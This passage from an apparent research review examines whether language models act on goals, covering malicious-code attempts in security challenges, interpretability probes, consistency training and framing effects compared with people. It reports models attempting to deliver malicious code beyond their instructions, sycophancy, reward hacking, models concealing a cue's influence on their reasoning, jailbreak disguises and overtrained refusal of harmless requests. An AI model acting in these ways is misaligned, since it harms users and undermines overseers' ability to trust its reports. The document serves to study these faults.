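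| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
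| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Mythos 5's conduct in July was therefore not just the result of one badly designed challenge. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 share the lowest rate, but their reasoning suggests that GPT-5.5, unlike Opus 5.5, might have attempted an easier attack. Removing the obstacles could test this. GPT-6 Astra's rate is the hardest to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. The attacks were still outside its instructions, but it may not have expected them to reach anyone.

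The hundred scenarios are all security challenges in which the permitted methods have already failed. They can support a claim about a tendency in such tasks, but they are a poor sample for a claim about a model's goals in general. A goal that a model really had should also show up in quite different work, such as handling a company's accounts or its old reports.

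## Evidence from inspecting and retraining models

Two office assistants could respond identically to every prompt in a test even if one works out what the manager wants and the other looks up each response in a list that happens to cover those prompts. Adding prompts makes this less likely but can't rule it out. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a sensible reply to everything a person might have said so far. It would pass any conversational test, but Block denied that it was intelligent.

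No real language model can store a separate answer for every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ possible twenty-token prompts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A model that handles new requests well must use a method that takes less storage than looking up each answer. It could still rely on shortcuts, such as using the word "kept" as a cue, that work for nearly every prompt people write.

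Researchers can look for such shortcuts inside the model. If they found the assistant's goal there, they could change it without changing the prompt, which would test Bishop's condition more directly than a new prompt does.

### Probes and interventions

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small separate program trained to predict something about the text from these activations.

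Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain probes with sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". A tester runs many true and false sentences through the model, records the activations and labels each set "true" or "false". The probe receives the activations and labels but never the sentences. The simplest kind computes

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

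where $h$ is the list of activations, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, the activations contain information that separates true sentences from false ones.

A model may not use the information its activations contain. To find out whether it does, a tester can change the activations partway through a run and check whether the output changes. The tester can add a chosen list of numbers to the activations, or use activation patching, which replaces them with activations from a run on a different prompt.

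Information that a probe can easily read from a model's activations doesn't necessarily guide the model's actions. In the maze study by Okcu and colleagues, a probe could place the model within one cell of its true position 95.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned in writing, but only 60.8 per cent of the time afterwards. Yet the model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs and preferences better after the reasoning.

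### Why inspection needs behavioural criteria

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't identify beliefs or goals by inspection alone. For example, a probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be detecting what experts widely believe rather than what is true, because the same labels might fit both properties almost equally well.

Even a state that tracks truth may not be a belief. Friedman and Duede cite four requirements from Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein: a system's beliefs should mostly be true, fit together, occur across different subjects and guide what it does. But a state could meet all four and still be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls an acceptance, something treated as true for practical purposes. An assistant might accept that an auditor will visit because it is safer to plan for a visit. A belief should change only with the evidence, so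 a tester can change what is at stake and see whether the state persists. An acceptance may disappear when a mistake would be harmless.

This is a good argument against replacing behavioural tests with probes. Inspection is still useful, though, because interventions can distinguish systems that behave alike. Suppose a tester finds the internal state that leads an assistant to archive reports after reading "The company wants its old reports kept", and replaces it with the state that leads to deletion. If the assistant has one representation of the wish to keep reports, the same edit should work for every other wording. An assistant that looks up each sentence separately would need a new edit for each one.

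### Representations shared across wordings

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features (patterns of activity that the researchers could interpret) were active in all three languages, including ones for smallness and for opposites. Other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word meaning "small" in the language of the prompt.

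The three prompts share almost no words, so a trigger word can't explain this result. The evidence comes partly from a simplified copy of the model, which is easier to interpret but doesn't reproduce everything the original does. The researchers therefore tested their explanation by intervening on the original model. A word and its opposite are also much simpler than a manager's request.

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies a longer chain of steps. Its stories involve two characters who each fill a container without seeing what the other does. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers hypothesized that the model first retrieves a label meaning roughly "the second drink", then uses it to look up the word "coffee".

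To test this, they ran Llama-3-70B-Instruct on a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the activations at the final token of this run into the run on the first story. The hypothesis makes an unusual prediction:

| Layers from which activations were copied | What they should contain | Predicted answer in the first story |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | "the first drink" | beer |
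| After 56 | "tea" | tea |

The model's answers matched both predictions. It answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories when the activations came from the later layers. The answer "beer" is more striking because it is wrong for both stories. If the model had simply stored the answer at the final token, it would have output "tea" in both cases.

The label depends on the order in which the story mentions things, which is a feature of surface form, but the answer still responds to content because the label passes on a difference in content. When the story mentions Carla first, both the label and the place it points to change, so the answer stays correct. The evidence covers only simple stories that the model already answered correctly, so it can't explain failures on altered stories such as the one about the transparent bag.

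### Amplifying a rival answer

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that contradict what a model knows. For example, a prompt might claim that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. While the model reasoned in writing, the researchers copied its activations into a separate run on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", replacing the activations at "x". If the continuation mentioned Paris, they counted the copied activations as representing Paris. Their score is the share of activations that represent the correct answer minus the share that represent the rival answer.

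| What the prompt adds | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the rival answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| A claim that the rival is correct | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The claim, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The claim, credited to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Asserting the rival answer lowered the score far more than mentioning it did, so the effect doesn't come from the word alone. But the neutral sentences, such as "New York is a city", don't connect the rival answer to the question. A better control would be "New York is not the capital of France", which denies the claim in nearly the same words. The score may also partly measure what the model is writing about, since a model that wrote several sentences rejecting the claim would represent New York too.

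The researchers then amplified the representation of whichever answer the model had not chosen. This made that answer more likely relative to the other in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the task and which answer they amplified. Chance would give 50 per cent. An increase of any size counted, so these figures don't show how often the final answer changed. The researchers also intervened while the model was writing its reasoning, so the intervention may have worked by changing the text of that reasoning. The results are good evidence that these representations affect answers, but weaker evidence that they are beliefs.

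### Probes for truth that fail

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes that used a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Friedman and Duede report that these probes failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated statements. The probes had learned from affirmative sentences and did not detect truth in general.

Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests why. They found two relevant directions in the activations. One separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements, and the other reverses when a statement contains a negation. In simplified form,

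$$h = \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and $t_G$ and $t_P$ are the two directions. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell the directions apart, because $p$ is always 1, so it learns their sum. If the directions are at right angles, its score for a negated statement is

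$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot h = \tau\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

If $t_P$ is twice as long as $t_G$, the probe will mislabel every negated statement. The probe's training examples cause this error, and the model may still represent truth.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, avoided this problem by training new probes on each altered set of statements. They added typing errors, negated the statements, put the words in an unusual order or translated them into French and Spanish. They then measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by its perplexity,

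$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\ldots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

which is high when the model gives the tokens $u_1$ to $u_N$ low probabilities. If a model gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20.

The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random true statement above a random false one. For Llama 3.1 8B, this chance was at least 96 per cent on simple unaltered statements. It fell as the statements became less familiar, and the decline was about four times as steep for statements made from exam questions. The researchers trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models and found the same pattern in every model family. The pattern remained when they used only questions whose original form the model had answered correctly.

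This is stronger evidence of brittleness than the failure under negation, because each probe had a chance to learn from the altered statements. But software made the alterations, and a bad translation or a badly placed "not" can change whether a statement is true. Severe typing errors can also make a sentence unreadable. The probes used activations from the last token only, and an unusual word order may leave the relevant information at other tokens. Using only the last token can't fully explain the result, though, because performance also fell when the researchers asked the model directly whether each statement was true.

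These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because a model can represent a concept the same way in two languages without knowing every fact that involves it equally reliably in both. For example, it can represent "small" the same way in French and English and still be worse at separating true sentences from false ones in French.

### Rewording and replacing a model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning is another intermediate step that researchers can change. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) took the start of one model's reasoning and had a second model paraphrase it. The first model then continued from the paraphrase and gave an answer. Its accuracy barely changed, which is evidence against the worry that the model relied on information hidden in the exact wording.

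A model that ignored its reasoning would also pass this test, so Lanham's team also inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the answers changed. The effect varied widely between tasks, so the answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

Okcu and colleagues made a larger change in their maze experiment, combining the prompt for one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. When they forced the model to choose immediately, it gave a probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning and 13 to 17 per cent to the move it had originally made for that prompt. The reasoning clearly affected the model's choice, but the model was following a description of the maze that conflicted with its prompt.

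The model also followed assertions made without reasons. The researchers added one sentence to its notes stating that its second choice was correct. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70 per cent, the added sentence always changed its top choice. Even above 95 per cent, it did so 62.5 per cent of the time. A neutral sentence changed the top choice in 9.6 per cent of cases. These changes show that the model responded to a claim in its notes, but not that it checked the claim against the maze.

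Edits to the model's activations had much weaker effects. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last twelve tokens of reasoning with those from another run redirected at most 20.8 per cent of choices. But the model still had access to the rest of its reasoning and may have used it to recover its original choice. Prakash's team got much larger effects by first locating where the model stored each piece of information. An ineffective edit is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the information.

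### Training a model to be consistent

If a model reacts to irrelevant cues, developers can try to train the reaction away. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, paired clean questions with versions in which a user suggests a wrong answer. They compared two losses, the quantities that training tries to reduce:

$$L_{\text{output}}=-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{clean}}\mid x_{\text{cue}}),\qquad L_{\text{activation}}=\left\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{cue}})-h_0(x_{\text{clean}})\right\rVert^2$$

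The first method trains the model to give its own response to the clean question, $y_{\text{clean}}$, when the cue is present. The second trains it to produce the activations $h_0$ that it had for the clean question before training. Its loss is an average over layers and over the tokens that both versions share at the end of the prompt.

Both methods reduced sycophancy. Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 67.8 per cent of the time before training, 79.5 per cent after output training and 80.1 per cent after activation training. Its accuracy on the questions without suggestions also rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash already avoided 86 per cent of the suggestions and gained only 3.2 percentage points from output training and 0.7 from activation training.

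The two methods changed the models in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, output training made the responses to clean and altered prompts more similar, but it made the activations for those prompts less similar. So a model can learn to give more similar responses without learning to process the prompts more similarly.

Training a model to ignore known cues is easier than training it to handle rewordings in general. Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets with several phrasings of each task, and tested them on 11 datasets of unfamiliar tasks. One method penalized differences between a model's output probabilities under different phrasings. It gave the best results for Llama 3.1 8B, but for both Qwen models it did worse than ordinary training with one fixed phrasing. Sadrieh concludes that the consistency learned this way did not reliably transfer to new tasks.

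Sadrieh also measured how different phrasings of the same task would change a model during training. For 57 per cent of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions. The conflict was greatest in the early layers, which might mean that later layers depend less on surface form, though Sadrieh didn't test this. A method that resolved these conflicts roughly halved the variation between phrasings in the two smallest models.

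That variation can mislead, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer shows none. Sadrieh therefore leaves out questions that a model gets wrong under every phrasing. But if a model gets a question right under half the phrasings before training and under none afterward, the question drops out and the average variation usually falls, which looks like an improvement. In one example from the thesis, the new method made a model consistent by making it wrong under every phrasing.

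Consistency training can also make an existing fault worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave models faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on examples in which the user's arithmetic was always correct and the model confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong arithmetic too. Consistency training reduced this fault in only 25 per cent of 174 runs. It reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way a task is scored, in 63 per cent of 175 runs.

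Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the Llama models without earlier instruction training, but hardly changed in those with it. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan's results to how the models behaved before consistency training. Irpan's models usually answered clean questions well, so consistency training extended that good behaviour to questions with cues. The deliberately sycophantic models were often sycophantic even without a cue, so the training reinforced their sycophancy.

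### Whether trained invariance is sensitivity to content

A consistency loss alone rewards a model for keeping its answer the same when irrelevant details change, but not for responding to the relevant ones. Suppose developers train the office assistant to ignore a colleague's opinion about the old reports. The table gives invented archiving rates before training and for three possible outcomes of training.

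| Request | Before training | Follows the request | Always archives | Ignores the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reports | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Keep the reports (a colleague would delete them) | 60% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Delete the reports | 10% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Delete the reports (a colleague would keep them) | 40% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Do what my colleague prefers (the colleague would delete them) | 10% | 10% | 90% | 50% |

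Each of the three trained assistants is consistent across the first two rows and across the next two. The third and fourth rows show which one always archives. Only the last row shows that another has learned to disregard colleagues even when the manager asked it to follow their opinion.

Pres and colleagues recommend combining a consistency term with an ordinary measure of accuracy, to prevent trivial solutions such as a model that always gives the same answer. Irpan's accuracy results rule out that failure, because no single answer would be right for most exam questions. A model with the fault in the last row could still score well, because the accuracy test contained no opinions that it needed to use. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might have learned to ignore too much.

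Their tests with jailbreaks come closer to measuring dependence. A jailbreak disguises a dangerous request, for instance as role-play, to get past a model's refusals. The researchers also tested harmless requests that look dangerous. A model that responds to content should refuse the disguised dangerous requests and answer the harmless ones. The table shows averages over two tests of each kind for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

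| Training | Answers disguised dangerous requests | Answers harmless requests that look dangerous | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% | 36 points |
| Activation training | 38.1% | 88.3% | 50 points |
| Output training | 5.7% | 75.5% | 70 points |

Both methods made the model better at separating dangerous requests from harmless ones, so it didn't simply learn to refuse everything. But output training also led it to refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests, which suggests it was partly reacting to their appearance. A more precise test would use pairs of requests that share the same disguise and differ only in whether they are dangerous.

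Training can also hide a cue's influence without removing it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, applied output training to two models and examined the questions where adding a cue still switched the answer to the one the cue suggested. On these questions, the trained models mentioned the cue less often, plausibly because the clean responses they learned to imitate had no cue to mention.

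Random variation is another possible explanation. Each model answered each version of a question only once, so some of the switches happened by chance. If training removes many of the cues' real effects, a larger share of the remaining switches are due to chance, and a model is less likely to mention a cue that didn't influence its answer. But this can't easily explain the results for Llama 3.1 8B. On kinds of cue that were absent from training, a second training method reduced the cues' influence about as much as the first did, without a significant drop in how often the model mentioned them.

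That second method rewards only how often a model picks the suggested answer, and leaves its reasoning free. Let $p$ be the rate at which the model picks that answer when the cue is present, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the rate when it is absent. A response gets the reward

$$r=-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response picks the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. With rates of 40 and 5 per cent, a response that follows the cue gets −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14. Training therefore lowers the rate without penalising a response for mentioning the cue.

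Developers could also train for dependence directly. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that learns a new fact and should then reject every statement that contradicts it. Similarly, if the office assistant learns that the company now keeps tax records for ten years instead of seven, it should protect an eight-year-old tax record, still allow the deletion of an eleven-year-old one, and stop telling staff that seven years is enough. A tester would need to leave some of these consequences out of the training, because an assistant could learn each one separately without connecting it to the new rule.

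## How people do on the same tests

People clearly act on their beliefs and goals, yet their choices also change with the wording of a question. If the sensitivity condition implies that these people aren't acting on their goals, it is too strict, and it would be unfair to hold language models to it. How strong this objection is depends on how people fail and whether models fail in the same way.

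### The disease problem

Decision theorists call invariance "description invariance". *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* describes it as one of the least controversial principles of rational choice.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known violation in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that the certain programme meant that 400 people would die. The average number of survivors is the same for both programmes:

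$$1\times 200=\tfrac{1}{3}\times 600+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0$$

*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* reports that 72 per cent of the first group chose the certain programme and 78 per cent of the second group chose the gamble.

This framing effect has replicated well. *Online panels in social science research* found it in participants from two online services, MTurk and Prime Panels. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave similar problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) tested 1,697 American adults on problems about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows how many people in each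 group chose the gamble.

| Group | "Saved" wording | "Die" or "lost" wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, 1981 | 28% | 78% | 50 |
| MTurk | 26% | 59% | 33 |
| Prime Panels | 36% | 63% | 27 |
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% | 40 |
| US adults, usual descriptions | 24% | 48% | 24 |
| US adults, complete descriptions | 25% | 35% | 10 |

The average effect is smaller than the original one. It is 0.31 standard deviations across 136 studies, or about 15 percentage points if people are evenly split between the options, according to figures collected in *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026).

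Part of the effect may be a reasonable response to ambiguous wording. "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 open, so a reader could take it to mean at least 200, and could likewise take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second. The last row of the table tests this explanation with participants who read both how many would be saved and how many would not. The gap shrank by more than half, but about ten points remained.

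The gaps are between different groups of people, so they don't show exactly how many individuals would have chosen differently under the other wording. Among the philosophers, the figures imply that between 47 and 89 in every 100 would have.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to reduce the effect by making half of their participants wait 15 seconds before each answer and asking them to consider other ways of describing the case. This made no detectable difference, and philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects showed them as much as anyone.

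The order in which people read moral dilemmas also affected their judgments. In one dilemma, somebody diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five, and in another, somebody stops it by pushing a hiker into its path. Of the participants who read about the diversion first, 24 per cent judged the two actions equally good or bad, compared with 45 per cent of those who read about the push first. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected other academics, even though philosophers have argued for decades about whether such cases differ morally.

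### Changes that affect models more than people

Some changes in wording affect models much more than they affect people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the result with a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. A model may answer "no" when you ask whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when you ask whether to stay on the call. Reversing questions in this way produced an average gap of 4.6 percentage points in people's answers and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models' answers.

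The models also had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment that looked for the source of both biases. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them, but the version without chatbot training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not. The biases therefore probably came from the chatbot training rather than from the human writing the model learned from first.

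In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend can kill an injured deer to end its suffering. The friend waits for your instruction in one version and will go ahead unless you stop them in the other, so a model that does nothing both times gets opposite outcomes for the deer. Gemma 3 12B did nothing in both versions of 55 per cent of the dilemmas, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 6 per cent.

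Doing nothing always meant answering "no" in this test, so a model that answers "no" to everything would also appear to prefer inaction. A question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would separate a preference for inaction from a tendency to answer "no", because there "yes" means doing nothing. Gemini's low rate of omission bias is also misleading by itself, because in another 23 per cent of the dilemmas its answers favoured acting in both versions, which is equally inconsistent. Gemini's answers favoured the same outcome in both versions in 71 per cent of the dilemmas, compared with 84 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, which had a higher rate of omission bias.

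People's answers to survey questions can depend on the wording. In 1941, Donald Rugg reported that 62 per cent of Americans would not allow speeches against democracy but only 46 per cent would forbid them, although the two amount to much the same thing. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on wording changes known to affect people's answers. The models generally did not react as people do, particularly those trained on human ratings of their answers. Models can also react to changes that carry no information. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as simple as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

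### Comparing a model with a crowd

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave versions of the disease problem to six models that answered without reasoning first. The framing gap ranged from 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. Students in the study who had read little extra information showed a gap of 19 points. The students always got the gain problems first, and the gain and loss problems covered different topics, so wording may not explain their whole gap.

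Even with identical problems, the percentages would be hard to compare. The figure for people comes from a crowd whose members disagree, while the figure for a model comes from asking the same model repeatedly. Suppose that the probability of choosing the gamble is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u+d)/s}}$$

where $u$ is how attractive the gamble is, $d$ is the push from the wording, and $s$ is how much choices vary for other reasons. Let $d$ be 0.5 under one wording and −0.5 under the other. If the options are equally attractive ($u=0$), a varied crowd with $s=1$ shows a gap of 24 points, and a model with $s=0.2$ shows one of 85, although the wording pushes both equally hard. If the gamble is clearly better ($u=2$), the crowd still shows a gap of 11 points and the model shows almost none. A large gap in one model may therefore mean only that the problem was a close call for that model.

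Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The models gave more uniform answers than the people did. Conversational models reacted strongly to framing and to the order of the options, more than people did. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely reacted to either. Unlike people, they mostly chose the gamble with the higher average payoff.

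That stability doesn't extend to every kind of decision. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on matters such as medical treatments and investments. One version of a question might give a 60 per cent chance of success, and the other a 40 per cent chance of not succeeding. The advice changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32 per cent of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's changed about as often as average. Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.6 per cent. A model can choose between gambles by calculating the average payoff, but no such calculation settles whether somebody should accept a treatment, so wording may have more influence on the advice.

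### Believable conclusions

In logic tasks, people and models both show belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. This fault has little to do with wording. For example, the argument "All tax records are reports; some reports are old; so some tax records are old" has a believable conclusion, but it doesn't follow, since none of the old reports might be tax records.

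*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), by Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, found that content biases reasoning in both people and models. On simpler inferences, it had only a modest influence on either. In the third task, the Wason selection task, participants choose which cards they must turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". People and models both did better when the rule was realistic, such as one about which reports belong in the archive.

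Belief bias has nearly disappeared in some later models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared models' accuracy on arguments where belief and logic agree and on arguments where they conflict. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 82 per cent when they agreed to 35 per cent when they conflicted, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 100 to 98.6. Larger models weren't always less biased, since the drop was 32 points for Llama 3.3 70B and less than one point for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

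A conclusion's believability depends on its meaning, so replacing every word with a synonym would not change it. A person or model with belief bias is responding to content, but judging whether the conclusion is true instead of whether it follows from the premises. The models that checked whether a claim was true, when asked whether the user believed it, made a similar mistake. Belief bias is therefore poor evidence that people or models respond to surface form.

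### Whether the failures have the same causes

People and models can give similar answers for different reasons. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several actors give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the lengths of lines. About a third of people go along with the actors. The open model gpt-oss-120B never went along when the prompt presented the task as routine, but did in 83 per cent of trials when it named the experiment. The model sometimes stated the correct answer and then overrode it. A framing effect in this model also depended on the prompt naming what was being studied, and was larger in an invented scenario than in the famous one.

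The philosophers showed framing effects whether or not they already knew about such effects. The model, by contrast, may have been producing the result the experimenter appeared to want. Two Llama models showed almost no conformity even when the experiment was named, so we can't assume this explanation holds for other models.

People and models also respond differently to seeing more than one wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave each participant a second problem with a different story and the opposite wording. Their reported odds ratios imply that about 60 per cent of participants chose the gamble on this second problem, whichever wording it had. That is roughly halfway between the rate expected from the new wording alone and the rate expected if participants had simply repeated their first answer. Participants thus became more consistent, but partly because they carried over an answer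 that the first wording had influenced.

The closest evidence for models comes from an experiment in which Chandramouli and Gernand let them read information cards before choosing. The cards described some outcomes as saved and others as lost. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards also gave reasons against the gamble, so a gap may have shrunk because the model was persuaded to play safe, rather than because it noticed that the two wordings were equivalent. Zhang and colleagues had more success by converting the probabilities to a standard form, which reduced changes of advice from 34 to 7 per cent in three models. But this removes the difference in wording, so the model doesn't have to recognise it. A better test of self-correction would put both versions in one conversation, vary which comes first, and check which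 answer the model revises.

### Two ways to read the comparison

These results could be a reason to lower the standard for what counts as acting on a goal, for people and models alike. A philosopher who chooses the gamble after reading that 400 people will die still wants to save lives. If a theory of action implies that this person isn't acting on that goal, the theory seems wrong.

The other reading keeps the condition and accepts that people, too, respond partly to surface form in these cases. It fits the disease problem better. The wish to save lives explains why the philosopher chose a programme at all, but if the other wording would have led to the other programme, that wish doesn't explain why the philosopher chose the gamble over the certain programme. Someone can act on a goal even if it doesn't settle every choice. People also tend to regard the influence of surface form as a mistake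 when they learn of it, which would be odd if the condition were too strict.

The disease problem is also designed so that both programmes save the same number of people on average. A wish to save lives therefore gives little reason to prefer either, and even a small effect of wording can decide the choice. If the certain programme saved 500 of the 600, presumably few people would gamble under either wording. Human framing effects are therefore an excuse for a model that wavers between two equally good options, but not for an office assistant that, because the manager wrote "firm", deletes reports it was told to keep.

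A small framing effect isn't enough to show that a model has good judgement. A model that always chose the certain programme would show no framing effect, however good the alternative was. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue for the general point in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

Testers could compare people and models more fairly by varying the number of people the certain programme saves and finding, for each wording, the number at which a person or model switches to it from the gamble. If a model switches at 180 under one wording and 230 under the other, the change in wording moves its switching point by 50 lives. Unlike the gap in percentage points, this difference doesn't grow just because a model answers more uniformly than a group of people.
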